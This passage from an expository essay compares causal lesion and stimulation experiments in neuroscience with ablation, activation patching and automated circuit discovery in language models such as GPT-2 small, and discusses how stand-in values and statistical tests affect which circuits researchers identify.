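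Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists use the phrase to summarise two experiments, not to define a class of objects. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process, and sufficient if extra activity of the gene causes the process to occur in excess, or where or when it normally wouldn't. A gene may be sufficient but not necessary if other genes can do the same job, and necessary but not sufficient if it must act together with others. Geneticists who call a gene sufficient don't mean that its DNA would do the job alone in a test tube of water. They add that "indispensable" is only a synonym for "necessary".

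This reply seems right about the choice of words. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay raises a more serious difficulty in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. She accepts that researchers needn't mention that a mouse needs lungs to cry, but she sees a problem with conditions inside the brain. Chemical messengers called neuromodulators can drastically change how a circuit works, and an experimenter who stimulates one area rarely knows what state they have left the next area in. Two laboratories that arrange a social encounter between mice slightly differently might put the downstream areas into different states, and so disagree about whether the same neurons are sufficient. Although everyone knows what the test tube lacks, researchers almost never know the full set of conditions in a brain that together produce a behaviour.

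Lindsay concludes that sufficiency is always conditional, and that researchers should work out the conditions. When an animal can still perform a task after a lesion, *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* likewise treats the lesioned area as dispensable only under the conditions of that test. On this reading, "necessary" and "sufficient" are harmless as long as a paper states its conditions. The Yoshiharas' replacement terms also need stated conditions, since "inducing" doesn't specify what else has to be in place.

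Neuroscience also has a problem that single-gene experiments avoid. Someone who disables a gene and later boosts it manipulates the same gene both times, but someone who silences and then stimulates a thousand neurons may stop the behaviour through fifty of them and start it through a different fifty. Anderson and Sternberg therefore recommend saying that the neurons are necessary and sufficient "as a population". They point out that even the fruit fly's pair of feeding neurons is ambiguous, because activating one of the two might be enough to start feeding while stopping it requires silencing both.

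They do not claim that such experiments explain a process. Tests of necessity and sufficiency show researchers which parts of a system to study. Researchers on the body clock, for example, spent years studying genes and proteins that rose and fell each day but were only readouts of the clock, until Konopka and Benzer found the *per* genes by looking for mutations that disturbed the rhythm.

### Double dissociation

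A lesion may impair one task and spare another simply because the first task is harder, so that damage almost anywhere would impair it. Suppose healthy animals score 90 per cent on two tasks, and animals with damage to area *A* score 50 per cent on the first and 90 per cent on the second. Area *A* may matter specifically to the first task, or the first task may demand more of the brain in general, and healthy animals have enough spare capacity to do equally well on both.

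A double dissociation removes much of this doubt by adding a second lesion with the opposite effect. If animals with damage to area *B* score 90 per cent on the first task and 50 per cent on the second, difficulty alone can't explain the results, because each task would have to be harder than the other. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported a double dissociation in humans in 1995. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain could say which colours had come before a loud horn, but didn't develop the usual bodily fear response to them. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides developed the response but couldn't say which colours had come before the horn.

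The result is evidence that each task depends on something the other can do without. Neither lesion alone could provide this evidence, and it helps with the problem in Klüver and Bucy's monkeys, where one lesion covered two structures. But it doesn't reveal what either area computes, or even whether the area is a unit with its own function. A microprocessor can illustrate why, because engineers already know what its parts do.

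### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon of several chips and reconstructed the wiring between all 3,510 main transistors. The simulation was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of one animal.

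They then "lesioned" the transistors, which are switches, one at a time by forcing each one's input high so that it stayed on. They counted a game as lost if the chip never drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them must be slightly off.)

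The 186 transistors that stop only one game when disabled are easy to misinterpret. By the usual reasoning, some are necessary for *Donkey Kong* and nothing else, so the chip must contain *Donkey Kong* transistors. If disabling one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stops only *Space Invaders*, the two form a double dissociation.

But the chip has no part dedicated to any one game. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose that *Donkey Kong* uses a certain instruction while it starts up and the other two games don't. Disabling a transistor which that instruction needs will then stop only *Donkey Kong*. If the experimenter adds a fourth game that uses the same instruction, disabling the same transistor will stop two games, so its label as a *Donkey Kong* transistor depends on which games the experimenter tested. Jonas and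 Kording therefore expect that such findings would not generalise to other games.

Two details of the method weaken the inference further. The lesions forced transistors on instead of removing them. The closest equivalent in a brain would be a neuron that never stops firing, which could disturb parts that don't need it. Some of the 1,560 transistors that stop every game when stuck on may therefore not be necessary. The test also checked only whether the chip could draw one frame, so a transistor needed only when the player jumps would count among the 1,565 with no effect.

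Recording from the chip also misled them. They found transistors whose activity strongly tracked the brightness of the most recent pixel, much as neurons in the visual system respond to features of an image. But none of the five transistors they show has a direct role in setting that brightness.

### Is a processor a fair stand-in for a brain?

Jonas and Kording raise this doubt themselves. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor. The brain evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. They answer that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, noiseless and open to any experiment. If a method fails on the chip, we would need a special reason to expect it to work in a brain.

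There may be such a reason for lesions. The difference between *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* lies in the program on the game cartridge, which isn't part of the chip where the experimenters looked for it. An animal has no separate cartridge, and learning changes the same connections that do the computing, so some of its neurons may well specialise in one behaviour. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing single neurons in a nematode worm, or the H1 neuron in a fly, can markedly alter behaviour. Their result still shows that a part isn't necessarily for a behaviour just because removing it disrupts only that behaviour, but it doesn't show how often that inference fails in animals.

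Tyler Benster makes a different objection in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* Computers tend either to run or to crash, while damage to a brain often alters behaviour subtly, so a lesion may reveal more about a brain than about a computer. Benster cites an experiment by Vladimirov and colleagues, who recorded from nearly all the neurons of young zebrafish as they swam to keep their place above a moving pattern. The researchers then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons whose activity had tracked the swimming. Destroying some groups made the fish swim less vigorously, while destroying cells in an area that researchers thought important for swimming and posture made them swim more often.

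Graded effects like these are more informative than a failure to start, but Benster concedes that lesions alone wouldn't explain a microprocessor. He is more hopeful about stimulation. An engineer who set the inputs of one transistor and watched its output would soon learn what it does, and could go on to small groups, then an adder, then the whole chip. Jonas and Kording similarly say that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could make the chip repeat a single operation. Benster's plan depends on knowing where one module ends and the next begins, and nobody knows whether the brain has modules of this kind.

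It also requires control of everything around the module. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, considers a chain of three brain parts in which an experimenter intervenes on the middle one. The first part processes the stimulus before the signal reaches the middle one, and the third processes the signal further before any behaviour appears. To work out what the middle part contributes, the experimenter must know what the other two do, and present methods can't hold them fixed.

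Mace's example is the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory identified cells there that were active while mice explored a new cage. They later reactivated these cells with light while giving the mice foot shocks in a different cage. When the mice returned to the first cage, where they had never been shocked, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells stored the memory of the first cage. According to Mace, this result fits at least six possible functions of the dentate gyrus, including two that are incompatible: storing the memory itself, and holding only an index to a memory stored in the cortex.

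Better-timed interventions can narrow the list. Bernier and colleagues used light to silence the dentate gyrus either while mice were learning to fear a cage or when they later returned to it. The mice did not acquire the memory if the area was silenced during learning, but they could still recall it if the area was silenced only on their return. A permanent lesion made before training could not have separated learning from recall, because the area would have been missing at both stages. Temporary inactivation is appealing largely because it can separate such stages and because it gives the brain no time to adapt.

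### When temporary silencing misleads

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) tested how temporarily inactivating a brain area affects skills that animals were already known to keep after a permanent lesion there. If silencing an area for an hour shows what the area does, silencing one that a skill doesn't need should not affect the skill.

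Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. Rats in an earlier study had kept this skill after losing their motor cortex, the area of the cortex most closely tied to movement. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. The rats' timing and paw movements deteriorated badly, even though the drug affected a much smaller volume than the earlier lesions had. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of the rat that had received the weakest dose. Ten days afterwards, it performed the skill as before.

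Stimulation produced the same contradiction. In five other rats, the researchers used light to excite the motor cortex at the moment of the first press, for either 50 milliseconds or a full second. The light caused no visible movement in resting rats, but it disrupted the skill.

Otchy and colleagues traced the cause in zebra finches. A male finch sings a learned courtship song, and a brain area called HVC generates its timing. HVC receives excitatory input from a smaller area, Nif. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. These birds first sang again two days later, and their songs were close to the originals. In five other birds, the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the formless babble of young finches or of adults without HVC. Injections above Nif, nearer to HVC, left the song unchanged, so the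 effect was not simply due to the drug leaking into HVC.

The researchers then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. They attempted this in 11 birds and destroyed more than 80 per cent of the target in four. Activity in HVC dropped at once. The birds began singing again after about an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their songs were back to normal by the second day. By the third, the pattern of activity in HVC differed from the original by no more than the usual drift in the recordings over that time. Larger lesions of Nif disturbed HVC more.

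An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the neurons in HVC form a chain, and that each fires when its input reaches 10 units. The previous neuron supplies 7 and Nif supplies 4, for a total of 11, so the signal passes along the chain and the bird sings. Without Nif, each neuron receives only 7 and the chain stops. Nif supplied input that the neurons needed to fire, but the order of the notes came from the chain within HVC. If the neurons respond to the silence by becoming more excitable, and their threshold falls to 6, the chain works again without Nif.

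A computer model by Otchy and colleagues works on this principle. In the model, losing the input from Nif made songs slower and more likely to break off early, and both problems faded as the neurons adjusted. The birds' songs changed in the same way. The researchers could not exclude other mechanisms, but relearning is unlikely because the rats did not practise the task between the lesion and the test, and the birds with damage on both sides did not sing for two days. In both species, the skill also came back in each animal's idiosyncratic form.

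The muscimol result is still correct. Nif was a cause of the song when the researchers silenced it, and the effect ran along a normal connection, so the intervention was not fat-handed in the philosophers' sense. But it would be a mistake to conclude that Nif computes or stores part of the song. Otchy and colleagues call a circuit "permissive" if the behaviour requires its activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. The same area can be permissive for one behaviour and instructive for another. For example, rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task, but not to perform it afterwards.

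Anderson and Sternberg illustrate the distinction with a car. Petrol is permissive, because a car won't run without it but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it further makes the car go faster. They propose to tell the two apart by increasing a part's activity and seeing whether the behaviour increases too. Exciting the rats' motor cortex changed the skill only by impairing it, so an experimenter who looked for any change, rather than an increase, would have mistaken a permissive area for an instructive one.

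While temporary silencing tends to overstate what a brain area does, permanent lesions tend to understate it. Anderson and Sternberg cite the same experiments to warn that an animal has days or weeks to compensate for a lesion, so a lesion without effect shows only that the brain can manage without the area, not that the area normally contributes nothing. *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, a 2018 review by Steffen Wolff and Bence Ölveczky, two members of the 2015 team, examines the assumptions, strengths and limits of these methods.

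An experimenter who finds that silencing an area abolishes a behaviour can check whether a lesion also abolishes it. If the behaviour never returns after the lesion, the area probably supplies something the animal cannot replace. If it returns, the experimenter can withhold practice to rule out relearning, and record from downstream areas to see whether they failed at first and then recovered. The recordings were possible in finches because researchers had already mapped the song circuit. In 2015 nobody had yet mapped the circuits behind the rats' lever presses, so Otchy and colleagues could only infer from the birds what had happened in the rats.

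## Ablation and patching: how circuits are tested in artificial networks

Researchers who silence part of a trained language model avoid much of the trouble that Otchy and colleagues had with rats and finches. The network doesn't learn during the test, so it can't adapt over days or weeks, though some parts can take over from silenced ones within a single run. But the researchers have to choose a number for the silenced part to output, because later components still need one as input, whereas a destroyed neuron sends nothing.

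Much of the evidence on how to choose comes from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one block of ordinary neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. The model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next word or piece of a word, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

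*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers measured success by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

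### Choosing a stand-in value

Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs. The two methods can give completely different results for the same part.

Suppose a network chooses between "is" and "are". Part *S* sends 4 when the subject is plural and −4 when it is singular. Part *B* sends 10 for every sentence. The last node adds the two values and subtracts 10, and the network writes "are" if the result is above zero. If a researcher sets *B* to zero, the result is −6 for a plural subject and −14 for a singular one, so the network always writes "is" and gets every plural wrong. If the researcher sets *B* to its mean, nothing changes, because the mean is 10. *B* therefore appears essential under zero ablation but useless under mean ablation.

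Both results are correct. The network can't work without a value near 10 from *B*, but that value carries no information about the sentence. Zero ablation detects anything the rest of the network relies on, including a constant, while mean ablation detects only what varies between inputs. Otchy and colleagues drew much the same distinction between permissive and instructive brain areas. Their muscimol injection was in effect a zero ablation of Nif. In the finch example with invented numbers, holding Nif's contribution at its usual 4 units would have kept the song going.

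Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and found the results noisy. They switched to mean ablation, since later components might depend on a part's average output. Every sentence in their test repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that a name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

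Resample ablation uses the value that the part had on another input, chosen at random. For *B* this changes nothing. For *S*, suppose that singular and plural subjects are equally common. Mean ablation sets *S* to 0, so the output favors neither singular nor plural and is always 4 units from the original. Resampling gives *S* the right value half the time and the opposite value the other half, which moves the output 8 units. The squared error is therefore 16 with mean ablation and 32 on average with resampling, so *S* looks twice as important with resampling if we measure damage this way.

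The extra damage occurs because half the time the network receives a clear but false signal about whether the subject is singular or plural. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect "spoofing" and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of what the part contributed. Spoofing also covers stand-in values that clash with the rest of the network's activity in ways that never occurred in training. They argue that we should keep spoofing as small as possible, because a part's importance depends on how well the network could do without it.

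Their optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least harm. For a network *M*, a part *A* and a loss *L* that measures how far two outputs differ, it chooses the value *a* that minimises the average of

*L*(*M*(*x*, with *A* set to *a*), *M*(*x*))

over the inputs *x* of the task. For *B* this constant is 10, the same as the mean. The mean isn't always the best choice, though. Suppose a part sends 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 20 on the tenth, and the next node fires if it receives more than 1. The mean is 2, so mean ablation makes the node fire every time, which is wrong on nine inputs out of ten. Setting the part to zero is wrong on only one.

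On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. Some reduction was inevitable, because no replacement that ignores the input can do less harm than the best constant, but the size of the reduction is an empirical result. Li and Janson conclude that older methods mostly measured spoofing.

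The ablation method also affected the ranking of components. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's value with its value on the same sentence with random names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Using zero ablation to find the ten most important heads will therefore give a rather different list from the reference.

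Optimal ablation also has a weakness, because its constant can carry information about the task, though not about a particular sentence. If every subject in a test were plural, the optimal constant for *S* would be 4, and *S* would look useless. Li and Janson fit their constants to the task's own sentences, so the constants can retain information that Wang and colleagues deliberately averaged away, such as the fact that a name is repeated.

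### Patching from one run into another

Activation patching also replaces an activation with one from another input, but the researcher chooses that input to differ from the first in one known respect. The test then shows whether the patched part carries that difference.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, patched activations in a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms. They ran it on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and stored the activations, then ran it on the sound of rain. When they copied the first layer's stored MLP activation into the rain run, the logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the network's classification changed. Copying the second or third layer's MLP activation also changed the classification.

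The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying a vacuum-cleaner activation into the rain run tests whether that activation is enough to produce the vacuum-cleaner answer, much like stimulating a brain area. The reverse patch tests whether the vacuum-cleaner answer depends on that part of the network, much like silencing a brain area. In this example, Cirillo and colleagues patched only into the rain run. They showed that each of the first three MLPs can change the answer alone, but the network might still recognise a vacuum cleaner if it lost any one of them.

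Each patch requires another run of the network, so testing thousands of parts takes a lot of computation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how sensitive the output is to each internal value. The method multiplies each sensitivity by the amount the patch would change that value. If the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of a part's activation, and the patch would add 4 units, the estimate is 2. This assumes that the output keeps rising at the same rate. If it levels off after the first unit, the real effect is only 0.5.

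Patching a whole head alters everything downstream of it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads. They run the model on the original sentence and replace the head's activation with its activation from another sentence, but only along chosen routes. Every other head still receives the original activation. Gurushankar and Grover's network-coding example lacked this kind of intervention, which would flip the bit on the top link without also changing what the middle link carries.

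### A circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they found three heads in the late layers that directly raised the logit difference. These "name mover" heads attend mostly to the indirect object, drawing most of their information from its position in the sentence. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers simulated each head attending fully to a name and looked at which words it would promote. The name was among the top five more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to.

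The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not John. Path patching into the name movers identified four earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Patching into those four heads then identified others that detect the repetition. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues count a head separately at each position in the sentence, and on that count the circuit makes up 1.1 per cent of the total. They left all the MLPs running in every experiment. The model could still do the task when they removed any one MLP other than the first, but not when they removed all the later ones together. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only when the MLPs are in place, much as a neuron is sufficient only when the rest of the brain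 is in a suitable state.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To judge the circuit, Wang and colleagues defined *F*(*C*) as the average logit difference when only the circuit *C* works normally and every other head is mean-ablated. *F*(*M*) is the same measure for the whole model. They then set three criteria.

A circuit *C* is faithful to a model *M* if the difference in their performance, |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, is small. The model scored 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, or 13 per cent, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance.

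Completeness requires the circuit to go on matching the model under damage. For every subset *K* of the circuit, someone who removes *K* from both should find that

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

is small, where *C* ∖ *K* means *C* without *K*. The toy network with the nodes *P*, *Q* and *R* shows why this is needed. Let *F* be 1 if the main output fires and 0 if it doesn't. The circuit that contains only *R* is perfectly faithful. But if we remove *R* from both, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the network still has *P* and *Q* and scores 1. The circuit *R* is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out a route that the network can use.

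Minimality requires every node in the circuit to do some work. For each node *v*, there must be some set *K* of the circuit's other nodes for which

|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

is large. In other words, removing *v* must matter at least once *K* has gone. In the toy network, removing *P* from the circuit {*P*, *Q*, *R*} makes no difference while *R* is there. Once *R* is gone, removing *P* stops the output, so *P* belongs in the circuit.

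This kind of minimality concerns the circuit that researchers keep, not the number of sites they would have to change. In the toy network, the circuit that passes all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria has three nodes, although silencing two would stop the main output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) goes further than Wang and colleagues by defining circuits as "minimal computational subgraphs" responsible for a task.

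Nobody could test completeness on every subset, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets even before counting positions. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the circuit did well. Then they built subsets one node at a time, always adding the node that widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and mostly had no obvious interpretation. In the minimality test, every part of the circuit changed the score by at least 1 per cent of its original value for some choice of *K*, though for some heads the change wasn't much larger.

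Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. Faithfulness alone would favor this simpler circuit, but random and group removals showed that it left out parts the model uses. Both circuits did about equally badly under the step-by-step search.

Completeness includes two familiar tests. If *K* is empty, it is the same as faithfulness, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient. If *K* is the whole circuit, it is the lesion test for necessity, in which the model without the circuit must do as badly as a model with every head ablated. For a *K* between these extremes, the biological equivalent would be to damage the same cells in an animal and in a model of its circuit, then compare the two. Minimality resembles lesioning a neuron after silencing the neurons that might substitute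 for it, such as destroying the Mauthner cell in a fish that has already lost the smaller neurons that can drive an escape.

The two fields' tests differ most for sufficiency. A neuroscientist who calls neurons sufficient has usually stimulated them while the rest of the brain worked normally. Researchers who call a circuit in a language model sufficient have ablated nearly everything else. That test is far more demanding, and nobody can perform it on a living brain.

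### Removing one connection at a time

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, through a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated that part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, matching "corrupted" prompts that don't, and a threshold. The algorithm starts with the complete network and works back from the output towards the input. At each node, it replaces the activation on each incoming connection in turn with its value from the corrupted prompt. After each replacement, it measures how far the remaining network's predictions differ from the original network's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

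Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.050. If replacing a connection raises the divergence to 0.055, the algorithm permanently removes that connection. If replacing the next one would raise it to 0.085, that connection stays. Because the algorithm always compares against the current network and not the original one, small losses can add up over many removals.

The order of removal also matters. In the toy network, an algorithm that starts with the connection from *R* to the main output removes it, because *P* and *Q* are sufficient without it, and ends with the circuit {*P*, *Q*}. If it starts with the connection from *Q*, it ends with {*R*}. No more connections can be removed from either circuit, but only {*R*} is the smallest possible one. In a large network, the smallest circuit is much harder to find than one that simply can't be reduced further. Conmy and colleagues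 report one task on which the order changed their results.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests ACDC, its circuit-finding algorithm, on circuits that other researchers had already found by hand. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number greater than 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in it. On the indirect-object task, when ACDC used the logit difference as its measure, it missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit. Removing those heads improves the score, so any method that removes whatever it can without lowering the score will discard them, even though the model uses them.

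ACDC's results depended heavily on the stand-in values. Conmy and colleagues preferred values from corrupted prompts because more projects had used them. They also cite an earlier argument that zeros and averages take a network too far from any activity that could really occur. Yet on two small networks with known circuits, ACDC did poorly with corrupted prompts and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. Nobody knows the true circuits for the language tasks, so Conmy and colleagues had to compare their results with circuits identified by people, which may include idle connections and lack important ones.

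The choice of ablation also affects how good the hand-made circuits look. Li and Janson searched for better circuits by giving each connection an adjustable setting between "replaced" and "kept" and training all the settings together. With corrupted prompts on the indirect-object task, this method needed 52 per cent fewer connections than the smallest ACDC circuit of similar accuracy. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit they found of the same size as the hand-made one had a 29 per cent lower loss. Under the other types of ablation, circuits smaller than the hand-made one had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson take this as a point in favour of optimal ablation, since people who had studied the model closely probably did find the important parts. That is plausible, but it relies on the hand-made circuit being good, which ablation was supposed to test.

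### Putting six circuits to a statistical test

A figure such as 87 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from small networks that researchers had built by translating a known program into weights. One reverses a sequence, and the other calculates what proportion of a sequence is the letter *x*. The other four came from trained models: the circuits for indirect objects and for later years in GPT-2 small, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences, and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

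Each of their three strict tests starts by assuming that the circuit is as good as it should be (the null hypothesis), then checks for evidence against that assumption.

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to beat each other on a random prompt. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit should win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
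- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full model's scores. If the two still vary together, something relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis is that a given connection matters. To learn what an idle connection looks like, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing connections from them. A connection in the circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that.

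| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion (built by hand) | passes | passes | passes |
| Reversal (built by hand) | passes | passes | passes |
| Induction | fails | passes | passes |
| Python documentation | fails | fails | passes |
| Indirect object | fails | fails | fails |
| Later years | fails | fails | fails |

Some of the failures are less serious than they look. A circuit that scored 3.55 on every prompt where the model scored 3.56 would fail the equivalence test because it would never outscore the model. A circuit that scored 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass.

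The indirect-object circuit's failure on minimality doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues either. They allowed other nodes to be absent when they judged a node's importance, while Shi and colleagues removed one connection from an otherwise intact circuit. Under this stricter test, any part with a substitute looks unnecessary. In the toy network, {*P*, *Q*, *R*} passes Wang and colleagues' test but would fail Shi and colleagues'. Even so, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-years circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Neither would count as a circuit by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition.

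The passes also need some caution, because a circuit passes when the test does not reject the null hypothesis, and a test that often misses faults will pass more circuits. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real faults.

They also ran two easier tests against random circuits. In the sufficiency test, the two circuits from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the hand-made indirect-object circuit has about 1,000 connections and a random 90 per cent of the model's connections will almost never include them all. In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from the rest of the model. When the random connections could come from anywhere in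 the model, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing them.

Surprisingly, for both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the entire model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Li and Janson's notion of spoofing may explain it. A model that runs entirely on the corrupted prompt's activations gives a sensible answer to the wrong prompt, whereas a model that mixes activations from two prompts has to process conflicting information. Shi and colleagues conclude that a knockout effect alone can't establish the quality of a circuit, a warning that applies equally to lesions.

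### Benchmarks and sparser networks

Conmy and colleagues had already compared ACDC with two other circuit-finding methods on the same tasks. *MIB* (2025) introduced a standard test for comparing methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has one track for locating circuits and another for locating the variables a network computes, such as which name occurs twice. Methods based on attribution patching and on trained masks, like Li and Janson's adjustable settings, did best at locating circuits. A later competition on this benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), scored entries by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method had to find good circuits at many sizes rather than at a single cut-off. Combining several methods helped, as did discarding components whose contribution was unstable.

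A circuit's good score on one set of prompts is weak evidence that it will score well on slightly different ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 that keep the 5 per cent of connections with the highest attribution estimates. On the usual scale, 1 means that a circuit matches the model and 0 means that it does no better than a fully corrupted model. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on a "letter" variant of the task did much better on the two-person sentences, scoring 0.42. If the model used a different circuit for each variant, the circuit found on a variant should outscore the others on that variant. The scores therefore suggest that the search is at least partly at fault.

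OpenAI researchers have tried changing how the network is trained instead of how its circuits are found. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a set level of accuracy. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, replacing activations with their averages over the general training data. At equal accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability.

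Gao and colleagues then ablated everything outside each circuit, and the circuit could still do the task. When they ablated only the circuit, the model did the task badly. The components of each circuit, taken together, therefore pass both of Kupfermann and Weiss's intervention tests, with isolating the circuit replacing stimulation.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a single neuron, one number inside an attention head, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the running total. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. These components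 have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. Some of the nodes in Gao and colleagues' circuits have the same meaning throughout the training data and others don't, so we can't assume that they are all specific to quotation marks, just as the microprocessor's transistors weren't specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 40 symbols only 0.05, so if the circuit works this way, the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make this mistake on longer lists, as did ordinary models of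 similar ability.

Wang and colleagues had used their circuit in a similar way. The circuit works by finding the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. They admitted that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. The bracket error is harder to guess, and it occurs on inputs outside the set that Gao and colleagues used to find their circuit. It is therefore better evidence for their account than another measurement of faithfulness on the original prompts would be.

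Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and each of the three simple circuits they examined by hand took about a day of work. To study ordinary models, they also trained sparse models alongside existing ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer, but they call these results preliminary.

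## Minimal circuits and how hard they are to find

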